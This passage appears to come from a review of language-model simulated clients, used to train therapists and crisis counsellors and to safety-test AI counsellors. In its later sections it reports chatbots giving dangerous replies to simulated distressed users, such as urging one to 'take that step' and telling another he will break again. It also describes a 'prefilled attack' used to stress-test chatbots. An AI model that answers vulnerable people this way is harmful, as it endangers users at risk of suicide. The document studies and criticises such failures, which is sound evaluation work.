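Only the first difference was statistically significant, and even that could be due to chance, because the researchers made five comparisons without adjusting for multiple testing. If the difference is real, the feedback may explain it better than the patients do, because students who used the videos heard about their mistakes from a person.

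The most common technical complaint, from 20 of the 25, was that the system didn't detect pauses. That is a serious fault in a course for therapists, who have to learn to use silence. Fourteen said the patients didn't feel realistic, and 13 wanted more emotion in the voices. The developers had already tried to fix the flat delivery by writing sighs and tearful breathing into a patient's instructions. The patient also stopped replying 44 times, 29 of them at the start of the conversation.

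Students still valued the back-and-forth that a video can't offer, and the chance to practise with an angry or silent client, which is hard to ask of a classmate. More worryingly, one student reported having "learned how to orient towards receiving positive feedback from CARE" instead of supporting a person. The study didn't measure skill, so it is unclear whether that student was unusual.

Twenty-two students feared that AI would replace the support they got from classmates, 19 wondered whether they were just testing a product, and 12 worried that the researchers were building an AI therapist to replace them. These were the most common worries, and they had little to do with how well the simulated patients worked. Some of the researchers had built CARE and others taught the students, which may have made some students hold back. The technology dates from December 2024, and newer voice models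 may well handle pauses better, but that won't reassure students who would rather practise with a classmate.

### Students who didn't ask about suicide

Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Train Future Clinicians in Depression Assessment*, had 148 medical students in Tübingen chat by text with a simulated patient for 20 minutes during their normal teaching. GPT-4 played one of three patients, designed to have mild, moderate or severe depression. The patients also differed in suicidality, which the researchers graded in four stages, from a passive wish to be dead to suicidal acts. The researchers told the students beforehand to ask about suicidality.

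Two experts closely examined 23 of the conversations. In 14 of them (61%), the student didn't adequately assess suicide risk, perhaps the most important question in the interview. Five of these students never raised suicide, and nine raised it but didn't ask enough about it. The other nine students covered it properly.

To find as many problems as possible, the researchers chose the 23 conversations behind the 61% figure from those of students who had misjudged the patient's depression and suicidal thoughts. Students who hadn't asked were more likely to be in that group. Of the 135 students in the full analysis, 67% identified the stage of suicidality correctly, though some may have guessed. The proportion of the whole class who asked too little is unknown but probably lower than 61%.

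Even so, the exercise revealed an omission that would be dangerous with a real patient. Holderried and colleagues report that many students found it hard to ask, even though they knew they should.

### Reticence or a misleading cue?

The simulated patients were sometimes very evasive when students did ask, partly because the researchers had instructed the model to be reluctant about sensitive subjects. However, the simulated patients never denied suicidal thoughts they were supposed to have. Holderried and colleagues consider the evasiveness true to some real patients, but say it may have given students a false impression of the danger. They recommend clearer signs of risk for beginners.

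Whether evasiveness is realistic or misleading depends largely on what happens when the trainee asks again. Suppose an invented client, Moira, has thoughts of suicide and is ashamed of them. A trainee asks whether she ever has dark thoughts, and she says, "I'd rather not get into that." Her reticence is realistic and leaves the question open. A trainee who then asks kindly and directly whether she is thinking of killing herself should learn more.

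If the model slips into reassuring the trainee, Moira may instead say that she has never thought about suicide, and stick to this however well the trainee asks. The trainee will then have followed up properly and still got the wrong answer. Real clients do sometimes deny suicidal thoughts, so a developer might write a denial into a persona on purpose. But the client should then show other signs of risk that a careful trainee can find, and the teacher needs to know whether the denial was deliberate. Otherwise the class may spend its discussion looking for clinical reasons for a software fault.

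A developer can check this by asking Moira the vague question, the direct question and a follow-up, many times each. If she is reticent, she should reveal more in response to the better questions. If she evades all of them equally, something is wrong, though the persona may not be the cause. In the interviews with simulated depressed patients, a commercial safety filter blocked answers about suicide, which a trainee could mistake for a refusal to talk.

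In Tübingen, evasive answers can't explain why five students never asked. They may explain why some of the nine others asked too little, but the published results don't show how many of those nine got an evasive answer. The experts also checked 230 student judgements about symptoms and traced only four errors to a student misreading what the patient said. Most of these errors concerned suicidal thoughts, though, so vague answers seem most likely to mislead students on that topic.

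The experts found 34 misleading statements about symptoms in the simulated patients' answers, and 33 of them made the patient seem more depressed than intended. The model also mixed up how a patient felt now with how she had felt earlier in her illness.

One persona was meant to have moderate depression, but the written case described severe depression. Three further experts read it and all found two symptoms that its creators hadn't meant to include, loss of interest and a change in appetite, which made the depression severe. In the class, 59% of students had diagnosed severe depression and 41% moderate, so in an examination the college would have marked most of them wrong for a correct answer. Asking a few outside experts to diagnose the written case before the class did would have prevented this, whereas improving the language model would not.

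### Safety planning on three psychiatric units

Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals*, tried a simulated patient with 20 nurses and nursing assistants working on three psychiatric units of a university hospital in Montpellier. The participants practised writing a safety plan, which a patient and a professional draw up together for use in a suicidal crisis. It lists the patient's warning signs, ways to cope alone, people and places that offer distraction, whom to call for help, and steps to keep dangerous things out of reach. Nobile and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which patients who received this kind of help had a 43% lower risk of suicidal behaviour, and the quality of the plan seems to matter.

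Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Sophie, a 30-year-old who had recently been in hospital after an aborted suicide attempt. Each participant chatted with her by text for about 20 minutes. The same model then acted as a psychologist and assessed the conversation against an 11-point rubric.

The staff rated the feedback 8.35 out of 10 and the resemblance to clinical experience 7.55. Their ratings of their own ability rose only slightly, from 7.8 to 8.1, and this rise, like the small rises in competence and in having the right tools, could be due to chance. Only their willingness to care for an actively suicidal patient changed significantly, rising from 6.65 to 7.75.

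There was little room for improvement, because these staff made safety plans regularly and 17 of the 20 had been trained to do so. The rise in willingness is harder to interpret, because it was one of five before-and-after comparisons and the study had no comparison group. More willingness to take on suicidal patients is probably welcome in an experienced nurse, but in a beginner it would be welcome only if skill rose with it, and the study didn't assess the quality of the plans. It also didn't check whether Sophie's replies were clinically accurate or whether the AI psychologist's assessments were correct, so the high rating for feedback shows only that the staff found it convincing.

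### Faults that experienced clinicians noticed

The 16 professionals who tested Client101 spent an average of 43 minutes per session with one of two simulated clients, Alice, who has anxiety, or Luke, who has depression. After 14 of the 15 sessions with Alice, they agreed that she told a coherent and convincing story for someone with anxiety. But they also said she seemed too robotic after 11 of those sessions, and said the same of Luke after nine of his 14, a problem that asking only about the story would have missed.

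The therapists told Cabrera Lozoya and colleagues why the simulated clients seemed "robotic". Alice summed up her thoughts clearly, was eager to try whatever the therapist proposed and steered the conversation back to her main problem when the therapist strayed from it. Luke repeated his reason for coming without ever describing a particular occasion. When one therapist offered him validation instead of a question, he replied, "I don't understand your question." Both clients answered instantly. However, one therapist said that Luke resisted help much as real depressed clients do.

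The researchers also compared the clients' language with 89 real webchat sessions. Alice and Luke both used more words for negative emotions than real clients did, and Alice used fewer negations, such as "no" and "not". Cabrera Lozoya and colleagues interpret this as a sign of compliance, since real clients sometimes reject suggestions. That may be right, but people also use negations when they aren't rejecting anything, as in "I can't sleep", so the therapists' complaints about compliance are better evidence.

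The subjects the clients talked about most came straight from their personas. Luke's persona mentions an ankle injury, and he kept bringing it up. Alice's mentions her mother and children, and she talked about family far more than real anxious clients did. Both clients stuck too closely to their profiles. Luke has only a page of text to draw on, while a real person has a whole life. The problem would get worse over several sessions, when a real client would have new things to talk about.

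In *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*, Bossio Botero, Yadav and colleagues (2026) had five experienced clinicians each interview the same four simulated patients, which spoke aloud. The clinicians used the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, which rates ten symptoms from 0 to 6. The developers had set each patient's scores in advance, with totals from 14 to 39.

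The clinicians' totals differed from the intended ones by an average of 5.8 points, enough to move a patient into a different severity category, and most were too high. Their agreement with each other was excellent, at 0.90 out of 1, although four patients are too few for a precise figure. As with the simulated eating-disorder patients, the scores were consistent but inaccurate. The cause is less certain here because the researchers didn't first test the clinicians on a case with a known score, so some of the excess may come from the clinicians.

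After all 20 interviews, the clinicians agreed that the patient had behaved in line with the profile. But they had just seen the intended scores next to their own, which probably encouraged them to agree. Several of the researchers work for the company Brooklyn Health, and the team found the clinicians through its own professional network. Even so, one clinician found a patient far too talkative for someone severely depressed, and another said that a patient kept her facts straight but behaved inconsistently.

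Speech solves only part of the problem with text, because one of the ten symptoms is how sad the patient appears, and clinicians normally judge that partly from the face.

### What crisis lines have published

The Trevor Project, an American crisis service for LGBTQ young people, was using a simulator well before ChatGPT existed. It introduced Riley, an anxious and depressed teenager from North Carolina, in March 2021, and Drew, a bullied Californian in their early twenties, that December. Drew reveals suicidal thoughts only to trainees who ask about them, according to the American broadcaster KEYT. This deliberate reticence is sensible because it gives trainees practice at asking. The service's head of AI told KEYT that most trainees had probably never typed such a question before.

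According to The Trevor Project (2021), trainees did their first two role-plays with the simulator, in their own time, before moving on to role-plays led by staff. More than 1,000 counsellors had trained with it by December 2021. These are the organisation's own figures, but there is no particular reason to doubt them. Its experience shows that a crisis line could fit a simulator into its training and keep people in charge of the later stages.

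Other statements go further than the evidence. The Trevor Project said in its launch announcement that the simulator maintained a consistent emotional narrative, but gave no test results. Google's *How AI helps volunteers support LGBTQ youth in crisis* mentions a rubric for human evaluation of the tool. Scores from that rubric could support the claim, but neither of the service's announcements includes any. The claim about the 1,000 volunteers also became stronger when it was repeated. The Next Web (2021) reported that the service had been able to add 1,000 volunteers since introducing the simulator, which suggests that the simulator caused the increase. Many of those people might have trained anyway, with staff playing the caller.

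Two former Trevor Project employees founded ReflexAI, according to Crisis Now, and the company has published something closer to outcome data. Its *Increased Practice Simulations and Feedback Results in Stronger 988 Counselor Performance* covers 174 counsellors at a Washington State centre that answers calls to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. Counsellors who had done at least eight simulations met the highest overall standard in 17% more of their real conversations than those who had done fewer than four. The difference was 18% for suicide risk screening and 16% for empathy.

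The analysis covers almost 42,000 real conversations, far more than any study of simulated clients, but its title overstates the findings. ReflexAI doesn't describe random assignment or any adjustment for differences between the groups. Counsellors who did eight simulations may have been keener, or may have joined when the centre was also improving its training in other ways. AI models did the scoring, and ReflexAI supplied the centre with both the simulator and the quality-assurance tool. The guide shows that counsellors who practised more scored better on the company's measures, but not that practice made them better, and it doesn't report how the callers fared.

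A centre could get much better evidence at little extra cost by choosing at random which new counsellors start with the simulator and which get it three months later. It would also need an independent measure of how they handle real calls, which may soon be available. *Cornell researchers track how crisis counselors learn from difficult conversations* (2026) describes a method that researchers at Cornell and the Crisis Text Line developed to study how volunteers respond when a real conversation starts to deteriorate. The method measures the sort of skill that a simulator is supposed to teach, though the researchers did not develop it to test simulators.

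*Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) describes a more cautious way to add a language model to Lilobot, a simulated bullied child used in work on the Dutch children's helpline. Rules still decide what the child believes and wants. The language model interprets the trainee's message and words the child's reply, using four approved replies as a guide. In an experiment, 37 graduates recruited online found this version more believable than the one with rules alone. They were standing in for helpline volunteers, so the result is limited evidence about training. When a trainee's message matches none of the expected types, the model answers without any approved examples, so the developers have the least control over those replies.

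### Distress and false confidence

Some trainees find these conversations upsetting. In Tübingen, students told their teacher afterwards that they felt emotionally affected, particularly by the subject of suicide, though Holderried and colleagues don't say how many did. In Montpellier, staff rated their discomfort at an average of 5.2 out of 10 and the emotional challenge at 6.2. Individual discomfort scores varied widely, so some people must have been far more uncomfortable than average.

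Discomfort isn't necessarily harmful, because these nurses face conversations about suicide at work, and practice that caused no discomfort would prepare them poorly. But participants filled in the questionnaire only a few minutes later, and nobody followed them up, so the study can't show whether the discomfort was a useful challenge or distress that lasted into the evening. Nobile and colleagues' view that the tool can be "confidently integrated" into supervised teaching is therefore a little hasty.

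To prevent harm, the Californian course had a licensed psychologist and the teaching assistant review each patient in advance, and used a filter to screen what the patients said. But nobody read the conversations as they happened, and no software checked for signs of student distress. No student reported harmful content, but Converse and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm there was none. A student who practises alone late at night may have nobody to tell, which is a strong argument for the debriefing and escalation rules that some standards require.

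The best evidence of false confidence is still the CARE trial, where trainees without feedback became more confident while their empathy fell. Other studies mostly show how false confidence could develop. In *Learning Through Simulation* (2025), counselling trainees in Texas talked to ChatGPT playing Omar, an anxious 22-year-old who is the first in his family to go to college. The researchers invited 212 students, received nine transcripts and interviewed four people. Those four said practice had calmed their nerves and built their confidence. They also called Omar "the world's most pleasant client", and one had solved all his problems "in just a few prompts". The study didn't test anyone's skill, and such a small group of volunteers may be unusually enthusiastic.

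### Stereotypes

The transcripts seem to show ChatGPT adding cultural details to a client called Omar without being asked, although the Texan trainees said it played culturally neutral clients unless they requested something else. The prompt gave Omar's name, age, student status and anxiety, but no ethnicity or religion. In conversation, he spoke of his parents' sacrifices, his fear of disappointing them and his reluctance to tell them he was struggling. The researchers praise this as a vivid portrayal of cultural pressures, but it could just as easily be the stock story that a model produces for any first-generation student, or for any young man called Omar.

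The study had only one client, so it can't settle this. A teacher could test it by renaming him Oliver, changing nothing else and counting how often his parents come up in 20 conversations. Bossio Botero and colleagues didn't specify or balance their simulated patients' race or social class, so their study can't show whether either affected how the patients spoke. The evidence of stereotyping in actual training is therefore limited, and much weaker than the evidence from questionnaires, where simulated people on low incomes were clearly too depressed.

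### Whose details go into the prompt?

None of these studies documents a trainee giving a model a real client's details, but the researchers don't seem to have checked. The Texan trainees found that the more detail they gave ChatGPT, the more realistic the client became, and they liked adding difficulties that resembled those of people they had worked with. A trainee who is nervous about an upcoming session is likely to want to rehearse it with a simulation of that client. Leaving out the client's name may not hide their identity if the prompt still mentions their job, town and divorce. The Texan trainees also used ChatGPT directly, not through a system run by their college, so the college had little control over what they typed.

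The privacy problems researchers have recorded concern the trainees. In California, students gave worries about data among their main reasons for not uploading their role-plays, and in the second course 14 of 25 were concerned about how the research team used their data. The team promised not to train AI therapists on the transcripts. It also assured students in the first course that CARE's model was self-hosted and didn't rely on commercial AI services.

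That was true only of the model that wrote the feedback. The program sent transcripts of the role-plays to OpenAI's GPT-4o to work out who was speaking, and in the second course the simulated patients ran on OpenAI's service. The researchers had opted out of letting OpenAI train on the data, and OpenAI's policy allowed it to keep only logs for monitoring abuse, for up to 30 days. These protections are reasonable, but a student deciding whether to upload a recording would want to know every company that handles it, especially if a classmate playing the patient drew on something from real life.

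### Has a faulty simulated client harmed a real one?

There are no documented cases linking a fault in a simulated client to harm to a real client, including in the pilots, trials and crisis-line reports described here.

This is only mildly reassuring, because almost nobody has been in a position to notice. The pilots didn't follow what happened after the class or session ended. ReflexAI's analysis included real callers, but it scored the counsellors, not what happened to the callers afterwards. A link to the training would also be hard to spot in an individual case. If a client attempted suicide after a counsellor had missed the risk, an investigation would probably look at the counsellor's notes, caseload and supervision, not at the simulated clients she had practised with a year earlier.

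## Simulated clients as tests of AI counsellors

Developers can test an AI counsellor before it talks to people in distress by having a second language model play the client. The results matter outside training too. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 13 to 17 million American adults already use general-purpose chatbots for their mental health.

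An automated test may run without anyone reading the conversations, so a fault in the simulated client can affect the AI counsellor's safety score unnoticed. In a training session, a supervisor can notice that the client is behaving oddly and tell the trainee to ignore it. If Gareth mentions his drinking in his first message, a counsellor can pass a test of uncovering hidden drinking without asking about it. If he becomes suicidal whenever anyone disagrees with him, a counsellor who gently challenges him will look dangerous. Repeating the test many times would make the score more precise but would not correct these errors.

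### An agent that reports every symptom

*The Average Patient* clearly demonstrates this problem. It treats the interviewer and model rater from its simulated interviews as an AI assessment agent, then compares the agent's PHQ-9 answers with the information given to the patient model, which was either a real person's nine answers or only a severity level.

Leaving out suicidal thoughts, the agent had eight symptoms to identify. Its agreement with a patient's real profile depends on how well it recognises both the symptoms the patient has and the ones the patient lacks:

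agreement = (share present × share of those found) + (share absent × share of those ruled out)

Patients with real profiles lacked 18.8% of the symptoms. The agent found nearly every symptom they had and ruled out 79% to 91% of the others, depending on which model played the patient. At 79%, its agreement was 0.812 × 1 + 0.188 × 0.79 = 0.96. A useless agent that reported every symptom in every patient would score 0.81, which is 15 percentage points lower.

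For patients described only by a severity label, the agent marked at most 0.3% of the symptoms as absent. When no symptoms are absent, the second half of the formula drops out and the useless agent scores 100%, however many such patients are added. For example, if Gareth has six of the eight symptoms, the useless agent gets two wrong. If the developer describes him only as moderately depressed, he will probably have all eight, and the same agent will get every symptom right.

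The agent's severity ratings were misleading in a different way. It placed 42% to 61% of simulated patients with real profiles in the right PHQ-9 range, but only 20% to 26% of those with just a severity label. For the second group, the researchers planned equal numbers of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe patients. Nearly all the patients in the three milder categories seemed more ill than their label, so the agent could be right only about the severe quarter. An agent that rated everyone severely depressed would also have scored about 25%.

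Human readers had similar difficulty, so the agent was not the main problem. Five graduate students who read some of the transcripts placed 35% of patients with a severity label in the right range, compared with 56% of those with a real profile. The students had no clinical training and read few transcripts from patients with a severity label, so this is a modest check. Whether the patients overshot their label or took it as a diagnosis, the test penalises an agent for correctly reporting what they said.

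Simulated patients can still be useful for testing how well a system ranks people by severity. With the 12 TalkDep characters, the agent chose the labelled severity range only 22% to 62% of the time, but its scores put the characters in nearly the right order, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95. A developer could reasonably use simulated patients to check whether a system can tell a very ill person from a slightly ill one, but not to check its PHQ-9 totals.

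### A client who can get worse

Unlike an assessment agent, which only has to describe a client, a counsellor tries to change one. A safety test for counsellors therefore needs a simulated client who can improve or deteriorate. Steenstra and colleagues built such a client in February 2026.

The simulated patients all have alcohol problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro plays each of them. The 15 personas combine five types of drinker, taken from a study of 1,484 people with alcohol dependence, with three degrees of readiness to change. Each patient has ten ratings from 1 to 5, covering hopelessness, negative beliefs about oneself, preoccupation with alcohol, craving, confidence in staying sober, tolerance of distress, motivation, ambivalence about change, feeling like a burden and feeling that one doesn't belong.

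Suppose the AI counsellor suggests giving up alcohol completely to a patient who believes he is beyond help. The patient model goes through five steps before it replies:

1. It interprets the message in light of the patient's beliefs, here as an impossible demand.
2. It updates the ratings, raising hopelessness from 4 to 5.
3. It writes down a reason for the change, such as that the therapist ignored his struggle.
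4. It chooses a way of coping, such as keeping control by intellectualising.
5. It writes the reply: "Easier said than done..."

After each session, a language model writes a journal of the patient's week and updates the ratings. It also chooses which of ten harms occurred, if any: relapse or heavier drinking, efforts to obtain alcohol, neglect of work or family, dropping out, worsening relationships, shame, suicidal thoughts, self-injury, attempted suicide and suicide. During the sessions, other models look for emergencies and check whether the AI counsellor assessed the danger, tried to reduce it, recommended emergency help and alerted a human supervisor.

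Steenstra and colleagues argue that human testers can't reveal harm that builds up over a course of therapy, because they are only playing patients and the conversation doesn't really affect them. That is true, but the conversation doesn't really affect a language model either. A suicide in this study is an event that a language model judged plausible after reading the session. The ratings help explain how the model reached that judgement, but the harm is still a prediction about a person, and its value depends on whether such predictions are accurate.

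### The leaflet that did the most harm

The researchers tested six sources of help. The first two used ChatGPT, running on a GPT-5 model, one with almost no instructions and the other with detailed instructions for motivational interviewing. The third was Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same detailed instructions. The fourth was the "Psychologist" character on Character.AI, a popular site for chatting with invented characters. The fifth was an AI instructed to shame patients and never show empathy, and the sixth was an official American booklet about drinking, which the patients read in instalments.

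Each source of help had 30 patients, with the more common types of drinker appearing more often, and each patient could have up to four weekly sessions. All 30 patients of the deliberately cruel AI dropped out after the first session. The test can therefore detect gross abuse, which is reassuring, though gross abuse is fairly easy to detect. The table shows the totals for the other five sources of help. The last column gives the number of crises in which the patient lost touch with reality or became severely dissociated.

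| Source of help | Harmful events | Suicides | Psychological crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, almost no instructions | 217 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini, motivational interviewing | 262 | 1 | 2 |
| Character.AI | 268 | 4 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, motivational interviewing | 362 | 1 | 12 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

The results for the booklet are the best reason to doubt these totals. The 30 simulated patients who read it suffered an average of 16 harmful events each in at most four weeks, and four of them died by suicide. People with serious drinking problems who get little help are likely to suffer some harm, so the booklet didn't necessarily cause it. But it is wildly implausible that 13% of people who read a health leaflet would die within a month. The simulated patients seem to be far too fragile, or the model that wrote what happened to them each week seems to have chosen harmful events from the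 list too often.

A test with overly fragile simulated patients could still rank the AI counsellors correctly if it exaggerated every system's harms equally. That is hard to assume here, because a Gemini model played the patients and another Gemini model was one of the counsellors. Given the same instructions, the Gemini counsellor had 100 fewer harmful events than ChatGPT. It may be the better counsellor, or Gemini patients may respond well to Gemini's way of talking. Steenstra and colleagues acknowledge that similar models may interact more smoothly with each other than with people. Repeating the test with patients played by another company's model would help show how much this affected the results.

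The totals also depend on how long patients stay, because someone who leaves early has fewer weeks in which to come to harm. The cruel AI had fewer recorded suicidal crises than the ordinary chatbots, probably because its patients left before one could develop. Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because patients who dropped out or died had no further sessions. Harms are also likely to cluster, since one relapse can lead to shame, a row and a missed shift. Counting these as separate events can make a difference between systems look more certain than it is.

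Given those doubts, the increase from 217 to 362 harmful events when ChatGPT received counselling instructions warrants investigation but doesn't prove that the instructions were dangerous. The researchers suggest that playing a therapist weakened the model's ordinary safeguards. The simulated patients may instead have responded badly when ChatGPT reflected their despair back to them. The instructions had at least one clear benefit, since they made ChatGPT assess risk more often in a crisis.

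The transcripts are more convincing than the totals. In one, a patient compared his depression to being trapped in a flooded mine, and the Character.AI psychologist debated how to get out until the patient said there wasn't even a "me" left. In another, the patient called himself a bad tool that people throw away, and the chatbot told him he was only going to break again. Steenstra and colleagues argue that a counsellor who does this has failed, however realistic the patient is. They are right that no counsellor should reply like that, but the transcripts don't show how often it would happen with people, because a simulated patient who keeps offering dark metaphors gives the chatbot many more chances to go wrong.

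### Checking whether the patients were real enough

The researchers checked the patients' realism in two ways, one of which provides little evidence. They had each simulated patient fill in established questionnaires and compared the answers with the assigned traits. The two matched closely, with a correlation of 0.97 for hopelessness, for example. But, as in the ADHD studies, the model could look up the answers in its instructions. Even then, its answers often put patients in the wrong category. Agreement on the severity of depression was 0.33, where 1 is perfect, although the answers ranked patients in roughly the right order.

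In the other check, nine people with experience or knowledge of treating addiction, six of them professionals, read 30 first sessions along with the simulated patients' changing ratings and journals. They rated the patients' realism 3.77 out of 5 overall. The lowest rating, 3.47, was for whether the patient could pass for a real one, and the highest, 4.27, was for whether the journals and harmful events made clinical sense.

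That last rating doesn't show whether the harms were too common. A suicide attempt after a cruel session can be plausible for one patient even if the simulation produces ten times too many attempts. Each reviewer saw only three or four patients, so they were unlikely to notice an unrealistic rate, but several of their comments suggest exaggeration. One reviewer compared a patient's language to "a dramatic Disney movie", though that reviewer also thought people might well write like that in a text chat. Others noticed that patients who were supposed to be ready to change sounded hopeless.

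Nine engineers, clinicians, safety testers and policy experts tried the system's dashboard. One tester doubted the simulated data until hearing how the researchers had checked it, then called it "the most sophisticated synthetic data that I've ever seen". Others asked how human counsellors would have done with the same simulated patients. That comparison would be useful, because if good human counsellors also lost several patients to suicide in a month, the fault would lie with the simulated patients.

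### SimAI and its network of symptoms

*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) models how a client's problems feed each other. Its system, released in November 2026, represents a person as a network of situations, thoughts, feelings, behaviours and physical sensations, with arrows showing which trigger or reinforce others. For Gareth, lying awake might lead to drinking, drinking to tiredness, tiredness to missing football, and missing football to loneliness, which leads back to drinking. A question about football could therefore bring up his loneliness even if the counsellor never asks about it.

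In SimAI, one small language model, the Observer, builds the network from a written profile, and another, the Actor, plays the client. Between 1% and 16% of the arrows start out hidden, meaning that the client doesn't yet recognise or report those connections. The Actor still receives the whole network, along with a note of which parts to hide. Unlike PatientAct, SimAI therefore relies on the model to withhold the hidden connections, and simulated clients have often been poor at withholding information.

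GPT-5 expanded 516 published psychotherapy cases into 3,096 client profiles. To train the Actor, the researchers had it play each client several times. The Observer read each conversation and tried to rebuild the client's network, and training favoured the conversations where its version came closest to the original. Although the Actor is instructed not to state the connections outright, this method rewards clients whose problems are easy to work out from what they say, while real clients often can't explain why they drink. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a good score shows only that the client matches the network, and doesn't establish that the network is true to a real person.

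SimAI's clients varied more between runs of the same short profile than those of Patient-Ψ, Roleplay-doh and Eeyore. This is useful for testing an AI counsellor, because one profile can produce several different people, but it is a drawback on a course where two students are supposed to meet the same client. The researchers didn't compare the variation with that of real clients. The network was not the main source of the variation, since the untrained model with only a profile scored 0.94 for variety of behaviour, compared with 0.97 for the full system.

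The user study is better evidence. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees each wrote a patient profile, then interviewed all four simulators playing that patient for about 15 minutes each, in random order and without knowing which was which. SimAI had the highest average ratings for authenticity (4.60 out of 5), resemblance to people seeking help (4.47), readiness for training (4.40) and suitability for novices (4.20). One participant praised a severely depressed simulated patient who gave short, exhausted answers such as "Numb" and "Not sure".

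SimAI did less well on the two remaining measures. It scored 3.87 for staying in role, compared with 4.47 for the best alternative, and 3.63 for challenging the counsellor, compared with 3.90. Both measures matter in a safety test because a simulated client that slips out of role may stop posing the risk the developer wanted to test, and one that is too easy on the counsellor may never bring out a dangerous reply.

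### What SimAI's safety test found

Li and colleagues then used 42 simulated users to test how chatbots respond to people who may be losing touch with reality. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average risk and GPT-4o the highest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest, but some of the failures were serious. One simulated user talked of shedding "the character", meaning his own body and mind, like a chrysalis. The chatbot told him to "take that step" and promised to meet him afterwards.

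The user study gives little support for this particular test. Participants could choose anxiety, depression, trauma, suicidality or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and none of the 30 profiles was in a category for psychosis. SimAI may play a deluded person well, but its high ratings came from playing people with other problems.

The safety test also loaded long conversations into the chatbots in advance, a method the researchers call a prefilled attack. This is a sensible way to test whether a chatbot can recover once a conversation has gone badly wrong. It is a much weaker measure of how often a chatbot would get into such a conversation by itself, so the risk scores are not estimates of the chance that a user will come to harm.

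### Should simulated clients come first?

The ethical case for starting with simulations is strong. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues argue in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) that it would be wrong to expose people in distress to a possibly unsafe system just to measure it. Real therapy transcripts are scarce, and privacy rules restrict their use. The researchers therefore want AI systems to pass tests on synthetic conversations before any clinical trial, much as a drug has to pass laboratory tests before anyone takes it. They say these tests would not replace the trial.

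An obvious objection to using simulated clients to test AI counsellors is that language models would be creating the tests for language models. Suhas and colleagues, who created two of the synthetic datasets they recommend, offer three replies. First, clinical experts checked the data, and the researchers compared synthetic sessions with real ones. Second, the right answers come from diagnostic manuals and treatment guidelines, not from the model that wrote the conversations. Third, they compare synthetic conversations to laboratory cells, which imitate the human body poorly but still reveal dangerous drugs before people are exposed to them.

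The reply about manuals and guidelines is the best of the three. A manual can show that an AI counsellor has invented a diagnostic rule, whoever wrote the client's lines, but it can't show whether a particular reply would have made Gareth drink. The comparison with real sessions is less reassuring, because it found differences in clinically important features, such as how therapists monitored distress. The researchers call these differences useful for finding where AI falls short, but the differences could equally be faults in the test material that would mislead a developer.

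The comparison with drug testing leaves out why researchers trust a laboratory test. They can compare its results with what later happens in animals and people, and stop using it if it predicts badly. Neither Steenstra and colleagues nor Li and colleagues have shown that the systems that score as safer in tests with their simulated clients are safer for people. Li and colleagues rightly describe their safety estimates as "conditional on the clinical validity and behavioral coverage of the simulator".

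A compulsory test could also do damage by being too strict. If regulators had used the harm totals from February 2026 to decide what the public could use, they would have banned the booklet first. A sensible compromise is to use simulated clients to find suspicious replies and have clinicians decide whether each one would be dangerous to a real person. A reply they judge dangerous is enough to send a system back to its developers. A system that produces no bad replies has passed only for the simulated clients it was tested with. If those clients were all talkative and had every symptom, it may never have been tested with someone like Gareth.

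Developers could find out how far to trust a simulator without putting anyone at new risk. They could test several AI counsellors on simulated clients, then have experienced clinicians play similar clients and see whether the counsellors ranked in the same order. This would be only a partial check, because the clinicians would also be pretending. Millions of people already talk to chatbots about their mental health, and some might agree to share their conversations and report how they felt a month later. If the counsellor that looked safest with simulated clients had the worst results with these people, developers would have good reason to stop relying on the simulator.

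## Standards and assurance proposals

Colleges can find plenty of published advice on using simulated clients responsibly. Some of it predates language models and concerns people who play patients, and some deals directly with AI. The purpose of this advice is assurance, meaning documented evidence that a system is safe and good enough for a stated use, with someone accountable for it. Nearly all of the advice is experienced teachers' opinion about what will prevent harm, and hardly anyone has compared courses that follow it with courses that don't.

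### Rules for people who play patients

The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) is an international body for people who train role-players. Its standards date from 2017 and are based on more than three years of discussion among experts.

Much of the work comes before any student arrives. The teacher sets measurable objectives, and subject specialists help to write the case, which has to reflect a real problem without stereotyping the people it represents. The case covers the patient's history and manner, cues, instructions for students and guidance for the feedback afterwards. The writers then test the case and fix its faults.

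Role-players rehearse until they play the patient accurately and consistently, and until two people playing the same patient behave alike. Trainers also prepare them for unexpected questions. Every student should face the same challenge in an important examination, but the role-player can adapt to the student in a practice session. Developers of simulated clients could do the same, using a fixed sequence like PsyCLIENT's for examinations and a responsive client like PatientAct's for practice.

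Most of ASPE's safety rules protect the role-player, who can turn down a part, take breaks, stop a harmful session and get help to step out of the role afterwards.

*Healthcare Simulation Standards of Best Practice® Professional Integrity* (2025) sets out duties for everyone in a simulation, including students. Xavier, Quinn and colleagues wrote it for the International Nursing Association for Clinical Simulation and Learning (INACSL), which has separate standards for the briefing before a session and the debriefing after it. Everyone must help make the session psychologically as well as physically safe, give honest and respectful feedback, and deal with bullying or rudeness. They must also keep the session confidential, including what people say in the debriefing. Only people with a legitimate educational reason may see recordings of a student, and how long the college keeps them depends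 on its own rules.

Most of these duties carry over to software, though some change form.

| With a human role-player | With a simulated client |
|---|---|
| Specialists help to write the case and try it out | Clinicians also diagnose the written persona without knowing the intended answer |
| Trainers rehearse the part until it is accurate and consistent | Developers run the client many times and compare its symptoms with those of real patients |
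| Trainers prepare the role-player for unexpected questions | Testers send vague, rude and irrelevant messages |
| The role-player can stop a harmful session | The trainee has a stop button, and a member of staff can step in |
| The programme looks after distressed role-players | The college looks after staff who have to read distressing transcripts |
| Staff restrict access to recordings | Contracts also restrict what software suppliers can keep |

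Role-players also notice when a student is upset, a job that is easy to overlook. An actor playing Moira, the invented client who is ashamed of her suicidal thoughts, would see if the student started to cry, but nobody would see it if the student were typing to a program at home. A college that replaces the actor has to give that job to someone else.

A human role-player can tell a student how a question felt and whether it made her trust him more. A language model can write similar feedback, but not from a person's experience of being asked the question.

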